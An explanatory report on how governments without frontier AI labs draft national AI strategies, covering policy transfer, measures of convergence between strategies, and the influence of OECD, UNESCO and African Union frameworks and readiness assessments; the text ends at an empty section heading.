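# How countries without frontier AI labs write AI policy, and where their ideas come from

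## Which countries have no frontier lab, and what are they writing?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and planned actions on artificial intelligence, usually without legal force. Canada's 2017 strategy is widely regarded as the first, and nearly half the world's states now have one. In almost all of these states, no domestic company trains the most advanced AI models. Their citizens, firms and ministries use systems built by a handful of foreign companies, and their officials write policy for a technology whose design they do not control.

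Those officials rarely write policy from scratch. They read other countries' strategies, adopt principles from international bodies, accept help from donors, consultants and technology companies, and sometimes draft with language models such as ChatGPT. Borrowing can give a small ministry knowledge it lacks, but the ministry may also adopt someone else's view of what the problem is.

### Who has a frontier lab

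A frontier lab is a company or institute, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States, that trains AI models at or near the highest general capability of the time. The number of countries with one depends on how "near" is defined. On a capability index compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the highest-scoring model at any time since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. A lag of months can reasonably be counted as "near", so only the United States and China have frontier labs.

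The United States and China are far ahead of every other country. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable new models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. In Epoch AI's running tally of large-scale models, the United States accounts for over half and China for a quarter, while the European Union has 45 models and the United Kingdom 42. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own.

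Five countries are harder to place. France has Mistral, which trains its own general-purpose models, though none has led Epoch's index. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) calls Mistral Europe's leading contender in large language models. Canada is in a similar position with Cohere, a Toronto company that sells its models mainly to businesses. In the United Arab Emirates, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has trained and released the Falcon family of models. The country has the money and the intent to compete, but its models are not at the frontier. South Korea's claim rests on its number of notable models, and "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Google DeepMind does frontier work from its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so whether the United Kingdom has a frontier lab depends on whether one counts by location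 or ownership.

A country can train its own language model and still have no frontier lab, as is the case in the Netherlands. Three Dutch research organisations launched GPT-NL, a government-funded Dutch-language model, in February 2026, and government agencies are piloting it. It appeals because it is built for Dutch and its data is transparently sourced.

### Strategies, policies, laws and guidance

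Governments publish several kinds of document on AI, which differ in what they require people to do. A strategy names the sectors where the government wants AI and what it plans to spend, as Kenya's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030 does (March 2025). A policy sets out the government's settled position and who is responsible for what. Ethiopia's government formally adopted one in June 2024. A law also binds people outside government. For example, Mauritius's Financial Services (Robotic and Artificial Intelligence Enabled Advisory Services) Rules 2021 cover only investment services. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) describes all three documents. Voluntary guidance carries no penalty. One example is the AI Playbook of February 2025, in which the British government advises public bodies on how to deploy and audit AI.

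A document's title doesn't reliably show what kind of document it is. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched for strategies in 205 states, including some that few other states recognise. They accepted any document that was strictly about AI and covered the whole country, so they included "action plans" and "policy frameworks", and Ethiopia is on the list. They excluded single-sector plans and general digital strategies with a chapter on AI.

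By this definition, 49 countries had released a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 strategies were in preparation, and five governments had called for one but not started work on it. Excluding the United States and China leaves 93 published strategies, or 88 if the five borderline countries are also excluded.

These totals are accurate to within a few countries. Faveri and Bhasin's lists name 93 countries with published strategies and 32 with strategies in preparation, and they put New Zealand in the second group although its government published a strategy in July 2025. Some drafts have come out since. Morocco was on the in-preparation list at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) included a Moroccan framework in its analysis of documents from thirteen African countries and the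 African Union. The paper also covers Ghana's, which Faveri and Bhasin had counted but could not obtain. In April 2026, the Dutch government, which has had an AI action plan since 2019, was preparing a separate strategy for AI diplomacy.

That leaves 75 states with nothing published, drafted or promised at the end of 2025. Twenty-six of them are in Africa, 17 are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 13 are Pacific island states. The gap is most complete in the Pacific, where Papua New Guinea was the only country besides Australia and New Zealand with even a draft under way. Shehu and Onunwa give a higher figure for Africa, with about 34 countries lacking any AI policy or roadmap. They seem to have subtracted the 20 countries they reviewed from the continent's total. They name Sierra Leone and Eswatini as examples, but Faveri and Bhasin found a published strategy in Sierra Leone and a draft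 in Eswatini. Several links in Shehu and Onunwa's report also carry a ChatGPT tag, so Faveri and Bhasin's state-by-state search deserves more trust on this point.

### One problem, two descriptions

Framing is how a document defines what AI is for, what can go wrong and whose problem it is. In most of the countries above, one fact a document can frame is that foreign companies supply the AI systems people there use.

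A country's lack of a frontier lab can be seen as a lag or as dependence, and each view suggests different policies. *Preparing to seize artificial intelligence opportunities with strategic national policies*, an August 2025 brief from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, treats it as a lag. It says developing countries "risk falling behind" and recommends assessing national readiness, training workers, building digital infrastructure and supporting AI adoption in particular sectors that need it. If the problem is instead that foreign firms hold the data and set the terms, faster adoption may deepen the dependence. The natural policies would then be rules on where data may go, conditions in public contracts, and a regulator with the staff to inspect what the firms are selling.

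Kenya's government uses both descriptions in one strategy. It wants the country to become Africa's leading AI hub, and it also lists data colonialism (outsiders extracting a country's data for their own profit), job losses and the power of large platforms as problems to govern. By October 2025, according to Shehu and Onunwa, the government had committed 152 billion shillings, about 1.1 billion dollars, mostly to infrastructure, while its AI bill was still a draft. Pledging money is easier than passing a law, so this difference isn't enough to conclude that the first description has prevailed over the second. Iluobe and Selvan also caution that the way a strategy frames AI can determine what counts as a policy problem without matching what the government carries out.

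Iluobe and Selvan divide the risks into proximate and structural, a pairing they put together from earlier classifications. Proximate risks are near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. During Kenya's 2022 elections, doctored audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. Structural risks are longer-term or cross-border dangers: AI-enabled power in the hands of a few states or companies, dependence on foreign systems, weaker democratic oversight, or advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) similarly distinguishes immediate from remote risks.

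The two kinds of risk differ more clearly in who can act on them than in when they occur. Dependence on foreign systems counts as structural, yet Iluobe and Selvan say it is building up now, and disinformation today can weaken the oversight that would keep power from concentrating later. A national parliament can do a good deal about election deepfakes with ordinary regulation and some cooperation from the platforms, but it can do very little by itself about how a foreign lab trains its next model.

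### How policies travel

A government's framing may be its own or come from elsewhere. Political scientists call the second case policy transfer. *Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) gives the standard definition, in which policymakers use knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas in one political setting to make policy in another.

The usual list of routes by which policies spread between countries comes from *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a symposium on why so many governments turned to free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. *Introduction* first considers the possibility that each government decided alone, for domestic reasons. This may also have happened with AI policy. ChatGPT reached much of the world within months of its launch in November 2022, so two ministries could have responded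 with similar documents without reading each other's. *Introduction* compares this explanation with four mechanisms of transfer, each with its own test.

The first is pressure, which they call coercion. A powerful state, or an organisation under its influence, changes a weaker state's incentives through threats, trade terms, loan conditions, or control over expertise. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted this particular policy, and trace the channel they used. If the pressure came from the International Monetary Fund, the countries that adopt the policy should be the ones that most need its money. Shehu and Onunwa report that progress on AI policy in countries still at the drafting stage, such as Botswana and Zimbabwe, often depends on donor partnerships. Those partnerships could be a channel for pressure, but this finding doesn't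 show whether any donor insisted on anything.

Competition spreads policies between rivals of similar standing. A government adopts a policy because countries that compete with it for investors or export markets have done so, even if it would not have chosen the policy otherwise. Testing for this means looking at a country's actual competitors, because openness to world trade alone is not evidence of it. Rwanda presents itself as a continental AI hub, Kenya wants to lead the continent, and Ethiopia hopes to become an African centre of excellence. These governments have reason to watch each other's tax breaks and data-centre deals, but their overlapping ambitions alone do not show that one country's policy changed another's.

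Learning means that evidence from abroad changes what officials believe will work. When countries are learning, they adopt policies that have measurably succeeded elsewhere. But officials seldom weigh all the evidence. They look at famous successes and at countries they are already in contact with, and they can learn the wrong lesson. Imitation, which the original article calls emulation, needs no evidence of success. A policy spreads because experts promote it, because admired or similar countries have it, or because respectable governments are expected to have it. Simmons and colleagues cite a study which found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones.

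Learning and imitation are hard to tell apart from outside, because both end with the same text in a second country. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) defines learners as studying a policy and its effects, and imitators as looking at the government that has it. The paper tests all four routes on antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For learning, it checks whether a city became more likely to adopt a law as more of the other cities in its state did, and for imitation, whether a city followed its nearest bigger neighbour. It finds evidence for every route. Smaller cities learned less well from others, were more exposed to economic competition and imitated more, while the effect of imitation faded sooner than the rest. The study covers cities rather than countries, and it measures learning indirectly, using wide adoption as a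 proxy for success. But it gives some reason to expect a government with three officials working on AI to copy more than one with three hundred.

Before writing its own strategy on AI diplomacy, the Dutch foreign ministry made a deliberate effort to learn from other countries. It commissioned Heijmans and colleagues to examine the strategies of the United Kingdom, Denmark, France and Singapore. They warn that most of the initiatives are too new for any meaningful evaluation, and advise the Netherlands against simply replicating them. Where there are no results yet, governments can still compare foreign plans and the reasoning behind them, but the strict test for learning, that a country adopts a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere, can rarely be applied.

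States can copy the forms of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) calls this "isomorphic mimicry", a term from the sociology of organisations. *Looking like a state*, a later chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, describes it as "looks like" taking the place of "does".

A public body can earn legitimacy and support by doing its job, or by resembling bodies abroad that do theirs. If ministers and funders reward "best practice" on paper and do not check performance, resemblance is easier. The new body may then receive tasks far beyond its capacity, fail at them, and end up less able to improve than before. Pritchett and colleagues call this premature load bearing.

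Some African AI strategies fit this description on the surface. Over half of the twenty countries that Shehu and Onunwa reviewed had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or monitoring, and ethical language seldom led to binding rules. The same pattern would appear if the strategies were just new, and Kenya's was seven months old at the time. Mimicry also isn't always harmful. Pritchett and colleagues give the example of hand washing, which reduces infection even among people who don't know why it works. Some borrowed parts of an AI strategy, perhaps a standard form for reporting incidents, may work the same way, though a regulator with a copied mandate and no engineers probably would not.

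## How alike are national AI strategies?

If governments borrow heavily from one another, their AI strategies should look alike, and on the broadest points they do. In the largest recent comparison, Faveri and Bhasin read 74 national strategies and found that 71 support AI research and 68 endorse ethical AI use, but only 23 make human rights a goal. How alike the strategies look therefore depends on which parts a researcher compares, and just as much on the method.

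### What the strategies share

Faveri and Bhasin sorted the contents of each strategy into goals (what the government wants), approaches (how it plans to achieve it) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They read the strategies once to draw up a list of codes and again to apply it, copying the passage that justified each code into a spreadsheet. For example, they coded Spain's 2024 strategy as supporting research partly because it mentions new university courses and training grants in AI. They then recorded each code as 1 if it was present in a strategy and 0 if it was absent.

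The most common goals are building national capacity (61 strategies) and becoming an AI leader (59). Research and development is a goal in 56, and skills in 49. Citizens' rights and participation in decisions are much less common themes. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation. Human dignity is a principle in fewer than 35, as is diversity and inclusion. National security is a goal in only 15, perhaps because many governments cover it in separate defence documents.

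Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged on ethical language without the commitments needed to put it into practice, and they warn of "ethics washing". Digital Action's *New Report* (2026) describes the same pattern in the Middle East and North Africa. The group chose eight countries but could not locate Tunisia's strategy and found no relevant published policy in Morocco. In the other six, ethical language was common but safeguards were weak, voluntary or missing, regardless of how far the country had got in adopting AI.

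The figure of 23 for human rights covers only strategies that treat rights as a goal. The codebook has a separate code for rights as a principle, so a government could promise to respect them and still not be counted among the 23. Safety is even harder to isolate, because the codes combine it with security, responsibility or ethics. None of the totals shows how many governments discuss, for example, losing control of an advanced system.

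Faveri and Bhasin's sample also leaves out strategies that were not in English. They put the number at 11, but their country list marks 20, including six of the nine Latin American countries with a strategy. When a government had updated its strategy, they included both versions. This probably makes national strategies look a little more alike than they are, since a government's second strategy usually resembles its first.

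### How to measure convergence

Convergence means that policies grow more alike over time. Near-unanimity in documents from 2017 to 2025 shows that the policies are alike, but they may have been just as alike at the start. The standard test is for sigma-convergence, a fall in the variation between countries from one period to the next (sigma is the symbol for standard deviation). Researchers can also track the direction of change, such as towards stricter or looser rules, and its scope, or how many countries it reaches.

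For a yes-or-no item the variance is easy to work out. Let p be the share of strategies that contain the item. The average score is then p. Strategies with the item score 1, so they lie 1 − p from the average, and strategies without it score 0 and lie p from the average. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Research support appears in 71 of 74 strategies, so p is 0.96 and the variance is about 0.04. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when an item appears in exactly half of the strategies. The table shows the variance for each item, based on the counts from Faveri and Bhasin. It also shows the chance that two strategies picked at random will differ on the item, which is easier to picture.

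| Item | Strategies (of 74) | Variance | Chance that two strategies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 | 0.04 | 8% |
| Ethical AI use | 68 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 0.21 | 43% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 0.16 | 33% |
| An item in exactly half (for comparison) | 37 | 0.25 | 51% |

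Fifty-nine strategies include becoming an AI leader as a goal and 59 leave out national security, so the two items have the same variance. Yet Faveri and Bhasin list the first as strong convergence and the second as divergence. This separates popular items from unpopular ones, which is useful, but governments can also be alike in what they omit. Measured by variance, they agree about as much on leaving security out as on wanting to lead. Human rights is a better example of real disagreement.

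When more strategies mention an item over time, countries may be becoming either more alike or less alike on it. If the share that mention it rises from one in ten to five in ten, the variance grows from 0.09 to 0.25, so the strategies differ more. If the share then rises to nine in ten, the variance falls back to 0.09 and they differ less.

Faveri and Bhasin plotted counts by year and did not calculate variances. Their counts also depend on how many strategies were published each year. There were 5 in 2022 and 12 in 2024, so an item that every government included would appear to have more than doubled. They acknowledge this problem and explain that percentages would be unreliable with so few strategies in most years. Convergence may well have sped up after 2020, as they claim, but these counts can't establish it. The paper provides much stronger evidence of how alike the strategies are than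 of how quickly they converged.

### National strategies and regional ones

Faveri and Bhasin also compared three regional strategies with the national strategies of the countries those strategies cover. The African Union's strategy matched its members' strategies most closely. Member countries largely share its priorities of growth, social benefit, ethical use and data protection, and only two goals in the national documents are missing from the continental one. Some African governments want to attract AI specialists from abroad, which is not in the continental strategy.

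EU member states and the European Commission agree on economic goals, skills and regulation. Member states cite human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission does, while the Commission puts more weight on diversity and inclusion. The Nordic-Baltic strategy shares five goals and ten approaches with the national strategies but omits many of their goals. Faveri and Bhasin regard it as closer to a declaration of values than a working plan.

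They suggest that African national strategies may match the continental strategy because governments with few AI specialists use it as a template. This is plausible, and fits the earlier evidence that smaller American cities imitated more. But a regional document that mentions nearly everything will match nearly any national document. One of the matches is Kenya's ambition to outdo its neighbours and become Africa's leading AI hub.

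The dates also limit what countries could have borrowed from the regional texts. The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, a month after Ethiopia adopted its AI policy, so Ethiopian officials could have used only a draft. In the European comparison, the regional text appears to be the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan. Faveri and Bhasin describe Ireland's 2024 strategy as mirroring the Commission's language on global leadership, but Irish officials cannot have taken that language from a plan published later. The wording in both documents could come from the Commission's 2018 plan.

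### Do the goals come with means?

A code of 1 can mean either a funded programme or a passing mention. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, examined whether strategies connect their goals to any means of reaching them. They describe their sample as "15-20" strategies from the OECD's policy database. Their table lists 20 countries, and every percentage they report for the goals is a multiple of five, which is consistent with a sample of 20. Ten of the countries are European and none is African.

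The study covers twelve objectives. Economic competitiveness appears in 95% of the strategies, scientific leadership in 90%, ethical or responsible AI in 85%, digitalising industry in 75% and changing the public sector in 70%. Workforce development and international collaboration each appear in 65%, regulation in 60%, social welfare in 55%, data in 50% and national security in 45%. The study gives no figure for the twelfth objective, environmental sustainability.

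Two coders then scored the link between each objective and each of ten policy instruments, such as research funding or public procurement. A link scored 0 if the objective or the instrument was absent from the strategy, 1 if both were present but unconnected, 2 if the text implied a connection and 3 if it explained one. The coders did the same for eight methods of anticipating the future, such as expert panels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.72 on the strength of links and 0.78 on whether an element was present at all. Faveri and Bhasin report no such check on their own coding.

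Economic competitiveness had the strongest links to policy instruments, mainly funding and new institutions. Ethical AI was common but often lacked detail, which adds a different kind of support for the suspicion of ethics washing, although the sample was mostly rich countries. The scores are of little use for judging how alike the strategies are, because they measure how well the parts of each strategy fit together, and two governments with completely different goals could both score highly. The choice of countries also affects the totals. National security is at 45% here and 20% in Faveri and Bhasin, and Azin and Zandhessami found it most prominent in the United States, China and countries aligned with them.

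### Different methods, different neighbours

*How countries write their AI futures*, a May 2026 LSE Business Review article by Antoine and Chalmers, scores the latest AI strategies of 56 countries on how much they emphasize eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The strategies come from x.Machina, an open archive of AI policy that Antoine and Chalmers co-founded. The scoring doesn't depend on keywords, so two strategies can get similar scores even if their vocabulary differs.

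They wanted to test a familiar map of AI policy, with an American model built on innovation, a European one built on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. If the map were accurate, each model should have a recognisable set of followers. The scores sorted the countries into four groups that look nothing like that:

- The United States is in a growth-oriented group with Australia, Britain and Ireland, but also Bangladesh, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia and Moldova. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Sweden are there too.
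- France and Germany are in the largest group, which leans towards ethics and regulation, with Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and South Korea.
- China is grouped with Argentina, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Lithuania, Peru and Singapore, whose strategies stress the economy and public services.
- Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi and the United Arab Emirates form a small group whose strategies touch only lightly on all eight themes.

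This is good evidence against using the three models to guess what a strategy contains, but weaker evidence that there are four real types. Clustering methods will generally find groups whether or not the data contain sharp divisions, and the article gives no measure of how far apart these groups are. A country's group also depends on which document is used. Antoine and Chalmers used the American AI Action Plan of 2025, and they point out that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States in a different group. Their list also includes Moldova and Malawi, where Faveri and Bhasin found no strategy at the end of 2025, so either those documents are new or the archive uses a looser definition.

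An earlier study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), grouped strategies and rated countries high, medium or low on six attributes, including data management and capacity development. QUT's *Leveraging national AI strategies for business growth* appears to describe the same line of research, covering 34 countries.

Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, compared vocabulary instead. They used a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that often occur together and estimates how much each document uses each set. Because the results depend on the model's settings, they ran thousands of versions and merged similar topics, which left 18 topics across the strategies of 53 countries and documents from the European Union and six UN-linked bodies.

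One topic, made up of words about programmes, ministries and labour markets, is prominent in documents from 30 of the 53 countries and from the EU itself. Most of the Latin American countries share another topic with Spain. The United States, China and Canada each have a topic that no other country shares to any great extent. If other governments had copied text from the American or Chinese strategies, some of that vocabulary should appear in their own. They could still have borrowed the ideas and reworded them, which a topic model would probably miss.

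The two maps group countries differently. The United States is on its own when strategies are compared by vocabulary, but close to Bangladesh when they are compared by emphasis. Japan and South Korea share a topic in Singh and colleagues but fall into different groups in Antoine and Chalmers. Denmark and Italy share the main European topic with France and Germany, but are grouped with the United States by emphasis. I think both maps could be right, since a country can use similar language to its neighbours while emphasising different things.

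Translation may also explain some of the similarity. Seven of the nine countries in the Latin American topic are Spanish-speaking, and one of the topic's characteristic words is "axis", a literal translation of *eje*, which Spanish-language plans use for a main objective.

Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tested four ways of analysing 63 UN texts by machine and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. MIT's *AI Governance Map* found that language models tend to credit a document with covering a subject when it merely contains governance-related language. This bias would make strategies full of stock phrases look more alike than they are.

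Strategies can also be alike in what they leave out. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 117 policy documents with a list of 137 elements in the AI supply chain. The documents come from the EU, the OECD and most of the 47 countries and territories studied. They tend to mention capital investment and finished products such as large language models, but omit materials, chip packaging and networking hardware. Yet the countries occupy very different places in the supply chain. Swiss companies are linked to nine recorded positions, only one of which is in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, and its own firms are linked to one. The gaps would probably vary more if each government had started from its own country's position.

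### When likeness is evidence of copying

Two strategies can match because one government copied the other, because both used a third text, or because both faced the same problem and reached the same answer. They can also match because both governments were responding to the same request. Singh and colleagues report that the EU asked each member state in 2019 to draft an AI policy. That request would have produced similar documents even if no ministry had read another's.

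The items that nearly every strategy contains are the least useful for telling these explanations apart. If 71 of 74 strategies support research, two unconnected governments would both do so about 92% of the time (0.96 × 0.96). They would both include national security as a goal only about 4% of the time. A rare item shared by two strategies is therefore a better sign of a connection, although two governments with the same hostile neighbour might both include it for that reason. Faveri and Bhasin say that the causes of convergence remain underexplored.

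Dates are the easiest evidence to check, and they are most useful for ruling out copying, since a government can't copy a document written after its own. It may have copied an unpublished draft, though, so the publication date alone may be months later than the date the text was available.

Shared wording is more telling if it is distinctive. A common phrase such as "ethical and responsible AI" proves nothing, but a long identical sentence, an unusual list in the same order or a repeated mistake is hard to explain without a link between the texts. To check whether that link is direct, a researcher has to search older documents for the same passage. If it appears in an international framework that both governments had read, they may have copied it from there without seeing each other's strategies.

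Citations show that the drafters knew of a source, or wanted readers to think they did. Officials may cite a respected body for its authority and take the substance from a source they don't mention. Successive drafts are better evidence of where a passage came from, because they show when it was added. If it appears the month after a foreign consultant was hired, that suggests the consultant supplied it, and the case is stronger if the same person worked on another country's strategy that contains the same passage. A named adviser without any matching text shows only that the adviser had a chance to influence the strategy.

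If strategies are alike because countries face a common problem, they should agree in substance more than in wording. The shared policies should also match the countries' circumstances, so that governments with the problem adopt them even without contact with each other. A provision that suits the source country but makes no sense in the adopting one, such as a duty for a regulator that doesn't exist there, suggests copying.

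In a study commissioned by the Dutch foreign ministry, Heijmans and colleagues present Singapore as a model for building a well-rounded strategy with limited resources, partly by choosing a few niches where it can keep an edge. If the Dutch strategy on AI diplomacy also concentrates on a few niches, the study will be an unusually clear record of when the idea reached the ministry. Readers would still need the strategy's drafts to know whether the idea was already there.

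## Which international frameworks and rankings do governments start from?

When two AI strategies match and neither government copied the other, both may have drawn on the same international text. These texts include principles that governments have endorsed, questionnaires that officials fill in with outside help, and rankings that score each country. A small ministry may encounter all three while writing one strategy, and they overlap because the questionnaires and rankings are often based on the principles.

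### The OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its non-binding AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Five are values for whoever builds or runs an AI system: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five recommend that governments invest in research, build up the data and computing that AI needs, create a policy environment for trustworthy AI, prepare workers, and cooperate with other countries. New Zealand's government relied on the Principles in its 2025 strategy.

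The Principles deal with danger mainly under robustness and safety. Since 2024 they have called for ways to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. A developer can build in an off switch, but a government whose citizens use a chatbot made in California can only endorse the principle and set conditions for the supplier.

In February 2026 the OECD published an index of how far countries carry out the Principles (OECD, 2026). It covers member countries and groups its 28 indicators under the five recommendations to governments. The five values, which include safety, have no headings, so safety counts only where an indicator for one of the recommendations covers it.

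Far more governments have endorsed the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. All 193 member states approved it in November 2021, according to UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) lists its ten principles and eleven policy areas. The principles overlap heavily with the OECD's, but the policy areas go further and include gender, culture, the environment, health and freedom of expression.

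The Recommendation deals mostly with the risk of harm from systems in use. Governments should allow AI only for legitimate aims and after a risk assessment, keep people in charge of decisions, and guard against technical failures. It also opposes using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. None of its eleven policy areas is devoted to the power of a few foreign suppliers or to losing control of an advanced system.

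### One assessment, step by step

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* explains that the Recommendation tasked UNESCO with developing two tools. The Ethical Impact Assessment examines a particular AI system, while the Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a whole country and is the one that feeds into national strategies. UNESCO staff wrote the methodology with guidance from outside experts, after desk research to turn the Recommendation's themes into concrete indicators. Its questions cover five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology.

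Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. It had published a national AI policy in 2021 and wanted to update it. UNESCO worked on the assessment for a year with the government and a firm called Foresight Consultancy. UNESCO's *Chile* has three parts, which match the order of the work:

1. **Questionnaire.** The team recorded what Chile had in the way of laws, institutions, skills, and social and cultural conditions. UNESCO had chosen the categories before the work in Chile began.
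2. **Consultation.** In 2023, more than 300 AI experts, civil society representatives and members of the public described their priorities and worries. A concern that the questionnaire had missed could enter at this point.
3. **Roadmap.** UNESCO recommended changes to institutions, laws and policies, and training. The stated aim was a responsible AI ecosystem in line with the Recommendation.

The government published its updated policy in 2024. UNESCO had written recommendations specifically for that update, so the link between the international and national texts is unusually well documented. Tracing individual sentences to their source is harder. A commitment to ethical AI could have come from the roadmap, the consultation or the 2021 policy, which already covered ethics. UNESCO's influence is most likely in passages that appear in both the roadmap and the update but not in the 2021 policy.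 If many Chileans raised a worry in the second step and it disappeared by the third, that would be evidence that the template had filtered it out.

Egypt's case has a more direct claim of influence but less public documentation. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* describes the readiness assessment's recommendations as part of the country's second AI strategy, for 2025 to 2030. The European Union helped pay for the assessment. The report was not yet public when the ministry and UNESCO announced it, so outsiders could not check the strategy against it.

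Georgia's assessment came before it had a national AI strategy. PMCG's *AI Readiness Country Report for Georgia and Ukraine* describes a contract, running from September 2025 to February 2026, under which the consultancy applied UNESCO's questionnaire to provide the evidence for the country's first strategy. The European Commission funded the work.

The findings from other countries are similar. Cambodia's assessment notes that the country has no finished AI strategy and that its institutions are fragmented, according to the summary in OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026). Namibia's report calls for AI-specific regulation and a national institute for responsible AI, according to van der Walt, in *Namibia lacks policy, infrastructure to be AI-ready*. On a questionnaire about whether a country has an AI strategy, an AI law and an AI body, each "no" counts as a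 gap, and the natural recommendation is to fill it. That recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, but a new institute in a country with few AI specialists could easily end up with more duties than its staff can carry out.

The same questionnaire also showed that Namibia lacks rules for the public procurement of AI, NBC Namibia reports. People discussing AI ethics in general terms would probably have missed this gap. For a government that will buy nearly all of its AI from abroad, the contract is one of the few places where it can set terms.

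### African guides and other toolkits

In its Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, the African Union asks governments to use AI for development, build skills and infrastructure, reduce risks, attract investment and cooperate across borders. The strategy also calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI, as OECD's *AI governance in Africa* notes. Kenya's strategy came out eight months later and cites the continental strategy as a "robust framework" for responsible use, according to Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026). The citation alone doesn't show which of Kenya's policies came from the continental strategy.

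Iida and colleagues found that 13 governments in sub-Saharan Africa promise in their strategies to monitor AI risks, but only four include a detailed method for assessing them.

Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, published its own AI blueprint in 2021, three years before the African Union's strategy. It covers skills, infrastructure, regulation and the path from research to products. Its clearest link to a national document is to Ghana's 2023 strategy, which the OECD lists as the work of the communications ministry with Smart Africa, the non-profit The Future Society and a programme of the German development agency GIZ. Co-writing a strategy is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, though Smart Africa could have contributed ideas that are not in its blueprint.

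Several other bodies offer guides. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has an assessment of how a government uses AI and how it enables AI in the wider economy. UNDP and UNESCO share material. For example, UNDP published Bangladesh's readiness report in November 2025 and introduced it with the UNESCO Recommendation. The World Bank published a handbook in December 2025.

The Digital Cooperation Organization, a group of 16 states founded in 2020, launched an AI readiness toolkit in 2025 with five pillars, 17 dimensions and 39 indicators. The pillars cover strategy and regulation, research, data and infrastructure, investment, and skills. The organisation tried out the toolkit in several member states, including Cyprus (Cyprus Mail, 2025). It had released a separate AI ethics tool two months earlier, so a ministry could complete the readiness toolkit without using the ethics tool. The organisation's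 staff developed the framework by comparing leading and emerging AI countries and identifying best practice. A government that follows it is therefore relying on the staff's judgement about what worked in countries it may never have studied itself.

### What officials said in Nairobi

On 10 and 11 March 2026, senior officials from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to share their experiences with AI policy. The OECD organised the workshop with France's development agency, the Agence Française de Développement, and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, which both gave money and technical help. Kenya's information ministry co-hosted it.

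Much of the discussion was about matters that general principles barely address. On farming, the OECD concluded that success depends less on frontier models than on soil maps, weather and price data, and advice delivered by people farmers already trust. Nigeria is developing Atlas, a language model for the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English, but isn't trying to match frontier models because training at that scale costs too much. Egypt has built an Arabic model called Karnak and uses it to process government documents.

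The conclusions on regulation fit poorly with the advice to Namibia. Most African countries already have laws on data protection, consumer protection and cybersecurity. The OECD says that where regulators lack capacity, enforcing those laws better may achieve more than creating new institutions. The case study gives less detail on systems that foreign companies develop and run. It mentions taxes on revenue earned locally and conditions for market access, but describes the available options as limited.

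The results feed into the OECD AI Policy Toolkit, which is still in development. OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a short questionnaire that identifies a country's existing policies and its priorities. An AI-powered module then suggests policy examples from elsewhere, based on the answers and the region. The intended users include development agencies and research institutions as well as ministries, so an adviser might run the questionnaire on a government's behalf. The Commonwealth has also built an AI tool to help governments draft policy.

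No African country belongs to the OECD, but the workshop gave officials from 12 African countries a say in the toolkit while it was still being built. Their influence is limited because the OECD intends the toolkit to support policies in line with its existing Principles. African experience can change which examples the module offers and how practical its guidance is, but it is less likely to change what the guidance says a good AI policy contains. A module that gives every ministry examples from existing policies could also make strategies more alike, unless it draws on a wide range of policies.

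### How a strategy becomes a score

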